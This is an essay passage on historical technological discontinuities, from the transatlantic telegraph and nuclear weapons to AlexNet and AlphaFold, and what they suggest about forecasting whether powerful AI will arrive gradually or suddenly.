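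The steam engine example supports the claim that first versions are poor, but that depends on what counts as the first version. Savery's pump failed, Newcomen's engine succeeded in one trade, and Watt's was useful in many. First versions will nearly always be weak if any device that works at all counts, whereas requiring them to be useful excludes weak ones by definition.

The steam engine fits less well with Korzekwa's claim that progress speeds up after a major advance. Newcomen's engine used only a little less coal in 1769 than it had half a century earlier. Korzekwa's examples from Atlantic travel do support the claim, since the average speed of a crossing doubled in roughly 300 years under sail and in about 50 under steam, then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. Even so, forecasters can't assume that a good version will follow a weak first one within a few years.

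### The Atlantic telegraph of 1858

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic carried a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria in August 1858. Sending it took 16 hours, or about ten minutes a word. The cable failed after three to six weeks, depending on the account.

An undersea cable stores electric charge along its whole length, so a sharp pulse at one end arrives as a slow swell at the other. The physicist William Thomson had worked out that the delay grows with the square of the cable's length. He wanted a thicker conductor and a very sensitive detector. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected this theory and tried to force signals through with about 2,000 volts, which probably destroyed insulation that was already faulty. The 1866 cable had a much thicker core and carried around eight words a minute, about 80 times as fast as the Queen's message.

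Despite its faults, the 1858 cable was a jump of about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate for short messages. At the speed of the Queen's greeting, 140 characters would have taken about four hours, while the fastest ships took over a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the 1866 cable as a further jump of 1,335 years. A first version can therefore be a terrible product and still break a record by a huge margin if the old method is slow enough.

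Forecasters had eight years' notice of a working transatlantic service from the failed 1858 cable. They also had notice of the 1858 cable itself, from earlier telegraph cables rather than from the record for crossing the Atlantic. A cable had linked England and France since 1851, and engineers had gone on to lay longer ones.

### The first non-stop Atlantic flight

A *threshold* is a level that some quantity must reach before a capability works at all. For the telegraph, that quantity was the length of cable engineers could lay and send signals through. A headline measure that counts only devices past a threshold can't show progress made below it.

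Liners, for example, held the record speed for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, because no aeroplane could fly the 1,600 miles or so between Newfoundland and Ireland. The Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which was the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Grace calculates that even with enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump.

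Aircraft got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because they lacked the range to cross. When Alcock and Brown crossed in June 1919, they took about 16 hours and averaged around 106 knots, about four times the speed of the best liner. Aircraft speed had grown from the Wrights' 26 knots (30 miles per hour) by an average of about 9% a year, which doubles it every eight years. If aircraft had reached the necessary range in 1911, the record would have roughly doubled instead of quadrupling, so the longer wait for range made the jump bigger.

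AI Impacts puts the size of this jump at 351 years. As with the brightness of light, the figure depends on which trend is assumed. Liners went from about 10 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, and if speed kept rising by the same amount each year, another 80 knots would take about 340 years. At Korzekwa's rate of one doubling every 50 years, a fourfold increase would take only a century.

Alcock and Brown's flight was also a weak first version. They took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in an Irish bog, and regular passenger flights by aeroplane across the North Atlantic didn't begin until 1939. In May 1919, less than three weeks before they landed, an American flying boat, the NC-4, had completed a slightly worse crossing. It went from Newfoundland to Portugal by way of the Azores in almost 11 days, which was slower than a liner.

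Someone who followed only the speed of Atlantic crossings would have had no warning of the first nonstop flight in 1919, but nobody following aviation would have been surprised. The *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for the crossing in 1913, and several teams were in Newfoundland waiting for good weather.

### Intercontinental missiles

The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, was the first intercontinental ballistic missile. By Grace's figures, missiles like it cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The 14 hours fits a 1945 airliner. The trip would have taken about ten hours at the speed of a British Canberra jet bomber that crossed the Atlantic in under five hours in 1951. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the jump equaled about 500 years of progress at the previous rate,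 and states with confidence that it was more than 100.

In this case physics made a small jump impossible. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its speed determines how far it goes. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, and assume the most efficient angle, its horizontal speed has to be

speed = √(g × distance ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this gives about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. That is 24 times the speed of the 1945 airliner. A missile travelling at, say, twice that airliner's speed would have come down long before it reached the other side. Once rockets were improving faster than aircraft, the first one to cross an ocean was bound to beat the record by a huge margin.

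Grace points out that an observer could therefore have predicted the jump by watching rockets. Soviet missiles provide a rough test. The R-1, a copy of the German V-2, had a range of about 270 kilometres in 1948, and the R-5 reached 1,200 in 1953. At that rate of growth, a missile would reach 6,000 kilometres, about the distance of the R-7's first successful flight, in 1958, which is only one year late. But starting from the V-2 itself, which had a range of about 320 kilometres in 1944, gives a prediction of 1964. The size of the jump was much easier to predict than its date. The test results were also secret, so few people outside the Soviet programme could have made either prediction.

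Even the R-7 was a poor weapon. It took most of a day to prepare for launch, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful.

### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the pattern of weak first versions. Engineers compare explosives by *relative effectiveness*, the mass of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. The best figure rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder to 2 over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500.

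Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so each took about 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes another 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, probably because of rounding. If gunpowder dates from around 800 and the best chemical explosive of 1942 scored 1.8, each doubling took 618 years and the jump equals just under 7,000 years of progress at that pace.

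The study also reports that other assumptions about the trend still give a jump of more than 3,000 years. That lower figure must come from leaving out gunpowder, because a straight-line trend would give about three million years. Unlike the argon flash jump, this one remains under any reasonable choice of baseline.

Progress then became even faster. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best weapon of 1960 at 5 million times TNT. That is ten more doublings in 15 years, or one every 18 months.

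One common explanation for the jump is that a bomb needs a *critical mass*. Each atom of uranium or plutonium that splits releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out, so nobody could start with a tiny bomb and gradually enlarge it. AI Impacts thinks the size of the jump had more to do with the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy than with the critical mass. The two explanations are compatible, since the critical mass explains why there was no weak first bomb and the energy gap explains why even a crude one was thousands of times better than TNT.

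Money also mattered. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But the spending may have been as much a result of the expected jump as a cause of it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that nobody would spend a little each year on something they knew would take a vast sum to build at all. Physicists mostly began to think nuclear weapons were plausible in about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's national output on them.

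Korzekwa adds that the first bombs were usable weapons because fissile material was scarce and the work was secret and hurried by the war. Without those constraints, he thinks physicists would probably have first built a test device too big and heavy to drop. Enriched uranium was so scarce that the air force dropped the Hiroshima bomb without a prior test of its design.

The exception looks smaller on other measures. AI Impacts estimates that early nuclear weapons cost about $16,800 for the equivalent of a ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars and excluding development. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. With development included, the nuclear figure rises to $111,000. The comparison somewhat favors TNT because it leaves out the rest of the conventional bomb. Still, there is no sign of a sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because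 people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, and so find many small ones.

It also took time to build enough bombs to matter. The United States had made only nine by the middle of 1946. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimates in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that nuclear weapons took about four years to develop and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives. Several readers replied that the slow bombers of the 1940s might not have reached Soviet cities anyway.

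### Could anyone have seen the bomb coming?

Physics gave a good estimate of the atomic bomb's power, which the history of explosives could not have done. In the last days of 1938 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out, partly from the known masses of atoms, that a splitting uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts. For a kilogram of uranium, that is about 20 million times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb weighed almost five tonnes, but only about one kilogram of its plutonium split, so the bomb released about 4,500 times the energy of the same weight of TNT. A physicist in 1939 therefore knew the upper limit, but not how close to it anyone could get, or when.

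Christiano similarly argues that there was good reason to expect a jump before it happened, because there are only a few physical ways to store energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. He thinks the case for expecting a jump was much stronger here than for any other technology.

The nuclear reactor is an even better example of a predictable threshold. Its behaviour depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, often uses this example because a tiny change in k around 1 has such a large effect. After 10,000 rounds of fission, k = 0.999 leaves less than one ten-thousandth of the neutrons, while k = 1.001 multiplies them about 22,000 times.

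But the physicists who built the first reactor, in a Chicago squash court in 1942, knew almost exactly when it would cross the line. If neutrons come from a steady source and k is below 1, the number in the reactor is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 − k)

A pile of uranium and graphite multiplies the neutrons from a source by 10 when k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to in the next generation, is 0.9. It multiplies them by 100 at 0.99 and by 1,000 at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's group counted neutrons as they added layers to their reactor and plotted the inverse of the count, which falls to zero as k reaches 1. The plot gave them a useful warning that the reactor's power output did not, and they predicted that the reaction would sustain itself at about the 56th layer. They stopped building at the 57th.

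Outsiders couldn't see these measurements. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had suddenly stopped publishing papers on fission, and concluded that fission researchers there were working on a bomb. Most people would have taken the missing papers for a lack of progress.

### Will a slightly worse AI come first?

Researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful often use these same cases. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the main statement of the gradual view. It calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has had.

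His argument starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build very powerful AI, somebody will build the worse version first. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay's premises in a written exchange. Yudkowsky accepted this one but thought it proved very little. He wrote that an almost-critical reactor did come before the critical one, but only an hour earlier, and that the Wrights built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none that simply flew 80% slower.

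Both examples are less convincing than they sound. Fermi's group had been measuring the approach to criticality for weeks. The Wrights' first version was very weak, since its first powered flight lasted 12 seconds and they needed two more years to make a practical aeroplane. But these replies don't help Christiano much if the weaker version has no effect on the world.

His next premise is therefore that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect. Yudkowsky calls this step invalid because a system can contain 95% of its successor's ideas without having even 10% of its impact. He asks which earlier company had most of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, or which currency came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expects regulation to prevent weaker AI from changing the economy much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of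 a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

The point about regulation seems stronger than the one about companies. In some markets, one company gets nearly everything, even when its product is only a little better. Customers could already order books online before Amazon opened in 1995. The Amazon example shows that rewards can be very unequal, but not that the technology appeared suddenly.

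Christiano also argues that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying to improve. Humans vastly outperform chimpanzees at technology with brains only about three times as large, which looks like a jump. But evolution wasn't selecting for technology, he says, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, if a modest change to a chimpanzee's brain could add so many abilities at once, then designs with that property exist, and AI researchers might find one.

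Some evidence on this premise comes from outside AI. In Grace's survey, 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. She also found fewer jumps in measures of overall performance than in secondary features. Crossing the Atlantic quickly was a prestigious goal for liners, and their speed records rose in small steps. This evidence favours Christiano's view only weakly, because the researchers chose the trends partly for their jumps and divided them into types afterwards.

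The sharpest disagreement is about AI that improves AI. Christiano expects systems that are mediocre at it to come before systems that are great at it. Yudkowsky thinks the gap could be as short as a month, or even an hour, because self-improvement might behave like a chain reaction with k close to 1. Fermi's experience suggests that somebody measuring the right quantity could see the threshold approaching. But nobody has a formula for AI research like the one Fermi used to relate neutron counts to k.

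Christiano doesn't rule out the sudden scenario. In the later debate he gave it about a 30% chance.

### Would people recognise the warning?

A precursor is no use as a warning if nobody believes it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that major technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people building them. His examples include Wilbur Wright's pessimism in 1901 and Fermi's in 1939. A fire alarm signals that there may be a fire and also makes it socially acceptable to leave the building, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect any event to do the same for artificial general intelligence.

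Two anecdotes can't show how often insiders are wrong, since people remember the failed predictions of those who then succeeded. Fermi's case is also less damning than it sounds, because his estimate was a fairly good warning for anyone who took a 10% chance seriously. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that the remaining 10% chance isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Within a few months, experiments had shown that fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

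The lack of agreement on what counts as a warning is a separate, harder problem. Physicists disagreed about fission in 1939 although they had the same data. A government or company could avoid some of this disagreement by deciding in advance which result would make it act, but that works only if the warning comes in a form it anticipated.

### An obscure method that suddenly works

Christiano's argument depends on many people working on the approach that succeeds. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement*, expects few people to be working on it. Byrnes, who studies how AI might imitate the brain, expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm that is closer to the human brain's and fairly simple at its core, rather than from large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text).

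He guesses that once such a method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A team of 30 could do that in a year or less. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by other forecasters, implies millions of person-years for the same step. He argues that anyone who expects a slower transition has to name a bottleneck that would keep an already impressive method from becoming superintelligent, and he can't think of one.

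Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear many years after they could have. His exceptions are wheeled suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. These do little to help his case, because few well-funded people were trying to invent most of them, while many are trying to build powerful AI. He could answer that few of those people are working on his kind of algorithm, but by that standard almost any surprise would count as coming from a neglected field.

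Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that an early version of the new method would be inefficient and need enormous computing power. He thinks researchers would probably also combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition. He sees efficiency as the bottleneck, and expects it to take a while to go from a system that needs 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to one that needs the same amount.

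Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and other board games by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it far better than any human. Greenblatt looked at one training run of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program of the same kind. Between about hour 15 and hour 40, the program went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat better than the best. That took less than three times as much computation, which seems to support Byrnes's view, but Greenblatt thinks a single run exaggerates the speed. He estimates that going from a skilled human to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computation, if each system were well designed for its budget. A company with spare data centres could close that gap much more easily than a small group could.

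Another reader argued that because evolution improves brains in small useful steps, a partial copy of a brain should be partly useful. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. The problem of the missing part therefore depends on whether researchers develop their own sequence of working systems or try to reproduce a finished one.

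### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Christiano's first premise has held up well so far. Companies have sold a long series of imperfect but useful AI systems, most somewhat better than the last, and no superintelligence came first. AI now writes much of the code leading companies use to build its successors, so it has been at least mediocre at improving AI for well over a month, without the sudden change Yudkowsky described. He could reply that these systems are still below the level he had in mind, but that would be hard to check because he never said how to measure that level.

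Yudkowsky's scepticism about economic effects has held up better. AI systems can now do work in mathematics and programming that very few people can do, yet world output is still growing at about 3% a year. He predicted ordinary growth right up to the end. Current growth is also consistent with Christiano's forecast, because the four-year doubling could still be ahead. But if AI becomes much more capable and still has so little effect on output, it will be harder to believe that weaker systems transform the economy before stronger ones arrive.

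Byrnes's view has had the least support so far. The strongest systems of late 2026 come from a few very large companies and still build on language models, and new training methods have mostly been additions to those models, as Greenblatt would expect. But Byrnes predicts almost no visible sign of the new method until it is nearly finished, so his view has also had the least chance to gain support, and the method's absence is only weak evidence against him. To test his view, a forecaster would have to follow small groups working on other kinds of learning algorithm, since the leading models' scores would reveal little about it.

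## Two public contests: image recognition and protein structure prediction

Researchers compiled most of the records discussed so far long after the events, when they already knew which technology had won. Public contests with fixed scoring avoid much of this hindsight bias. The organisers choose the measure in advance, keep the answers secret and publish everyone's scores, including the losers', so any plateau or precursor in the results was recorded at the time.

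Two such contests in AI led to famous breakthroughs, AlexNet in image recognition and AlphaFold in predicting the shapes of proteins. Both contests are famous largely because of these breakthroughs, so they share the bias towards successes in Korzekwa's sample. Contest results also cover only the methods people entered, which matters a good deal for AlexNet.

### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted into more than 20,000 categories by people recruited online. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. Each program made five guesses about what each new photograph showed, and its *top-5 error* was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

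*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
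| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

For comparison, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people who tried the task without training got a median of 19% wrong. The better of two trained annotators got 5.1% wrong.

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 used features that engineers had designed by hand, such as summaries of edge directions in each small patch of the picture. The programs learned only the last step, sorting pictures into categories using those features. AlexNet learned the features as well, from the raw colours of the pixels.

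AlexNet's closest rival in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The Xerox team's error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. The older approach may have been stalling, but one bad year is not enough to show a plateau. The organisers had also replaced 90 of the categories with breeds of dog, which may have made the test harder.

### AlexNet's precursors

AlexNet is a *convolutional network*. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across a picture to detect patterns wherever they appear, then applies more filters to the results to detect larger patterns. Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network with this layered structure, in Japan in 1980, but he had no good way to adjust all its layers towards the right answer.

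In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes using *backpropagation*, which works backwards from each error to find how much every weight in the network contributed to it. By 1998 a system from LeCun's group was reading several million bank cheques a day. Convolutional networks were in commercial use 14 years before AlexNet, but for reading characters rather than recognising objects in photographs.

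Larger networks needed far more arithmetic than ordinary processors could do in a reasonable time. Graphics processors, developed for video games, do many simple calculations at once. By 2006, researchers were using them to train convolutional networks. Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, then wrote much faster code for training deep networks on graphics processors.

In 2011 they won contests on handwritten Chinese characters and on German traffic signs. Their system misread about 0.5% of the signs, less than half the error rate of the people who took the same test. In 2012 they won two more contests, on tracing the edges of neurons and on finding dividing cells in breast tissue.

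So AlexNet's basic method was already winning contests, though not the one that most researchers in object recognition cared about. They had some reason to wait for better evidence, because the traffic signs came in only 43 kinds and filled most of each picture, while ImageNet had 1,000 object categories, photographed from many angles against varied backgrounds.

The only earlier ImageNet result that might have seemed relevant was discouraging. In 2010, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology entered Hminmax, apparently a model of the brain's visual system related to the neocognitron, and got 54.4% wrong. This didn't show how well layered networks in general could do, because nobody had yet entered a large convolutional network trained by backpropagation.

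### What AlexNet added

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It has five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has about 60 million adjustable weights, roughly a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known network of 1998.

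With that many weights, a network can memorise 1.2 million pictures. Krizhevsky and his colleagues made this harder by showing the network randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured versions of each picture. They also used a new technique called *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in two of the layers at every training step. A unit then can't depend on any particular other unit, so it has to learn something useful by itself.

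To speed up training, they used units whose output is max(0, x), where x is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The output of older types of unit levels off when x is large, so changing their weights barely affects the error and learning slows. On a set of small pictures, a network with the new units reached the same training error about six times as fast as one with older units. Krizhevsky also split the network between two graphics processors because it didn't fit in the memory of one. Training took five or six days.

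Finally, they averaged the predictions of several networks. A single network had an error of 18.2% on the practice pictures, and averaging five reduced it to 16.4%. The team's best entry, which used extra ImageNet pictures from outside the contest for training, reached 15.3%.

Dropout was only a few months old, but most of AlexNet's other ingredients were not new. Hinton and a student had used max(0, x) units in 2010, and LeCun's group had trained on distorted copies of digits in the 1990s. The most important recent additions were probably a large enough set of labelled pictures, available only since 2009, and graphics processors powerful enough to train a network on it. The 23-year gap between LeCun's postcode reader and AlexNet was mostly due to the lack of these two things, and AlexNet came about three years after they became available.

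### How large was AlexNet's jump?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the calculation behind the group's finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump. The winning entry's error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and by 9.4 from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years. Subtracting the one year it took leaves a jump of about three years.

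A straight line is probably the wrong trend, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The researchers repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error and with 1 divided by the error, and got jumps of four and six years, respectively.

Those estimates rest on two earlier contests, which AI Impacts acknowledges are too few to show the shape of a trend. The organisers also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between those contests, so part of the 2.4-point gain may reflect easier pictures.

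The other 2012 entries provide a different baseline. Without AlexNet, the winning error would have fallen from 28.2% to 26.2% in two years, or one percentage point a year. The table compares AlexNet's jump under this slower trend with AI Impacts' estimates.

| Scale | Years, from the 2010 and 2011 winners | Years, from 2010 to the best rival in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 3 | 10 |
| Logarithm of the error | 4 | 13 |
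| 1 ÷ error | 6 | 17 |

The second baseline isn't clearly better than the first, because the categories changed again in 2012. But using it changes the answer from well under ten years to about ten or more, so the finding that AlexNet was no large jump is weak. The gap between AlexNet and its rivals is much more certain. It was nearly ten points, and Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that chance in the selection of test pictures could account for only about half a point either way.

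AlexNet also began a faster trend. The winning error fell by 36% in 2012 and by an average of 36% a year over the next two years. AlexNet's gain was therefore typical of the progress that followed, much as the argon flash looks ordinary beside later light sources.

### Proteins and the CASP contests

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a particular shape. Laboratories can read the sequence of residues cheaply, but determining the shape by experiment is slow and expensive, so biologists have long wanted to compute the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has measured how well they can do this.

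CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, takes place every two years. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have worked out but not yet released. The organisers publish the proteins' sequences, and research groups send in predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing who made each prediction.

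The main score is called GDT_TS. A computer lays the predicted shape over the real one and counts the residues that are close to their true positions. According to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, the score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

where Pₙ is the percentage of residues within n ångströms of the right place. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.) If 30% of residues are within 1 ångström, 55% within 2, 80% within 4 and 95% within 8, the score is 65.

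According to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a random model typically scores 20 to 30, a model above about 50 usually has the right overall shape, and one above about 75 has many atomic details right. A model that scores around 90 is about as good as an experimental structure, which also has errors.

Modellers can predict the shape of many proteins by using a similar protein of known shape as a template, but the hardest targets have no such relative. In their overview of the 2014 contest, the organisers wrote that prediction without a template had been "largely stuck for the last decade", though it often worked for small proteins (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2016, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*). In *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), the systems biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi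 similarly describes ten years of relative stagnation.

### Finding which residues touch

One way to predict a protein's shape is to first predict which residues touch each other. CASP began scoring this step separately in 1996, so progress on it can be measured apart from progress on the whole structure. In *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12*, Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues (2018) count two residues as in contact if they are less than 8 ångströms apart. The most useful contacts are between residues at least 24 places apart in the chain, because they show how distant parts fold together. For a protein of 200 residues, the assessors take the 40 predictions of these contacts in which a group is most confident, and *precision* is the percentage of those 40 that are correct.

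The evidence for contacts comes from evolution. Related proteins in different species have similar shapes but somewhat different sequences. If a mutation makes one residue larger, a residue touching it may have to become smaller to make room. Two positions that tend to change together across thousands of related proteins are therefore probably close to each other.

Researchers recognised this in about 1994, but precision stayed at around 20% from 2000 until 2014, even though the number of known sequences grew enormously. Moult and colleagues attribute many of the wrong predictions to a basic statistical error. If residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together, even if they are far apart.

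A simplified example shows the problem and the cure. Suppose that the changes at A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do those at B and C. The correlation between A and C will then be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 although they never touch, and this false contact will outrank a real one elsewhere with a correlation of 0.5. The cure is to ask how strongly A and C are related once B is taken into account:

(r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) ÷ √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

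Here r_AC is the correlation between A and C, and so on. The formula gives zero for A and C, but 0.62 for A and B after allowing for C, so the correlation from the real contact remains. Actual proteins have hundreds of positions and twenty kinds of residue, so the new methods fit a single model to all the positions at once.

By AlQuraishi's account, Alan Lapedes and colleagues worked out the basis of this approach in 1999, but they could test it only in simulations because too few sequences were available. Martin Weigt and colleagues made it work on real proteins in 2009, and Debora Marks and colleagues used it to compute whole shapes in 2011. The lack of data caused the delay of about ten years, as statisticians and physicists already knew how to separate direct from indirect effects.

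The new methods made no visible difference in the 2012 contest. *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning* gives two reasons. First, the methods needed many related sequences, but proteins with many relatives usually also have a known template, so they rarely appear among the hardest targets. Second, the best existing programs, which used neural networks and other machine learning, did not yet include the new statistics. A forecaster who treated the 2012 results as a fair test would have dismissed the approach, which had first worked three years earlier.

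### From contacts to AlphaFold

In 2014 the best precision rose to 27%. In *New encouraging developments in contact prediction* (Monastyrskyy, D'Andrea and colleagues, 2015), the assessors already said that this seemingly small gain indicated a breakthrough, partly because predicted contacts had produced a far better model of T0806, a protein of 256 residues, than anyone had previously managed for a hard target of that size.

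Kinch, Li and colleagues report on another test from the same contest in *Assessment of CASP11 contact-assisted predictions*. Giving groups the correct contacts significantly improved their models of most targets, while predicted contacts helped much less. The programs that turned contacts into shapes could therefore benefit from better contacts, and the predicted contacts were a bottleneck.

| Contest | Best contact precision | Shapes of hard targets |
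|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 21–22% | Almost no proteins longer than 100 residues above 50 |
| 2014 | 27% | Two unusually good models of large proteins |
| 2016 | 47% | Half of the 32 longer than 100 residues above 50 |
| 2018 | 70% | Trend above 60 even for the hardest |
| 2020 | No further gain | Trend about 85 for the hardest |

The CASP assessors don't summarize the headline score the same way every year, so the last column shows the order of events but can't be used to calculate a rate of growth.

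In 2016 the precision of protein contact predictions nearly doubled. Schaarschmidt and colleagues found that 26 groups beat the best result of 2014, so the gain was not just one team's luck. Its size is less certain. Buchan and Jones (2017), whose automatic server reached 43% precision, thought that limitations in the assessment might have made the server look better than it was (*Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*).

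The organisers have given different accounts of how much the better contact predictions of 2016 improved the predicted shapes. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, described dramatic improvements for hard targets and credited better contacts. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), largely the same people, wrote in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that contact precision in 2016 had still been too low to have a big impact on the shapes. The later account may partly reflect how much bigger the next two improvements were. If it is right, contact precision gave a clear warning two years before the shapes improved greatly. If the earlier account is right, both measures rose clearly in 2016, and the only advance warning from contact precision was the faint one in 2014.

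The next gain came from neural networks. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first use of deep learning in CASP contact prediction to 2012. It became much more effective once researchers treated contacts as a picture. A protein of 200 residues becomes a grid of 200 by 200 possible pairs, and the network predicts which pairs touch. Researchers could then use the convolutional networks that had won the ImageNet contest, including the very deep kind introduced by ResNet in 2015, which made the breakthrough in image recognition a direct precursor of the one in protein structure prediction.

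By 2018 the best precision was 70%. Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues point out in *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* that progress was so fast that the 2016 winner would have finished below the top third in 2018. The organisers had checked that the hard targets of 2014, 2016 and 2018 were about equally difficult.

AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, produced the most accurate shapes overall in 2018. It predicted the distance between each pair of residues instead of just whether they touch, an idea the program RaptorX had introduced shortly before. For each pair, AlphaFold assigned a probability to every small range of distances. It converted these probabilities into a score that was higher for less likely distances, then adjusted the whole chain step by step to lower the score. RaptorX reduced each pair's probabilities to an average distance and a spread, while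 AlphaFold used all of them.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a largely new design, in 2020. It produces atom positions directly instead of stopping at distances, and replaces convolutions with *attention*, a method that lets a network learn which parts of its input matter to each other. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96 targets. Other groups had improved too, and many now surpassed the 2018 AlphaFold, but they outscored AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

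Contact precision didn't improve in 2020, when the main score made its biggest gain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that most of the creative effort had gone into predicting distances. Contact precision had been a good guide to progress while shape prediction depended on contacts, but it stopped being one when researchers found a better method.

### What moved first, and who noticed

The protein contests fit Korzekwa's pattern well. A plateau of about a decade ended with a modest advance in 2014, and the breakthrough followed four years later if one counts AlphaFold, or six if one counts AlphaFold 2. The advance was a direct precursor, since DeepMind's 2018 entry used the same evolutionary evidence. Contact precision would have helped a forecaster because researchers knew why it had stopped improving, why the new method fixed the problem, and that better contacts would improve the predicted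 shapes. Without those explanations, a five-point gain would have been much weaker evidence of a coming breakthrough.

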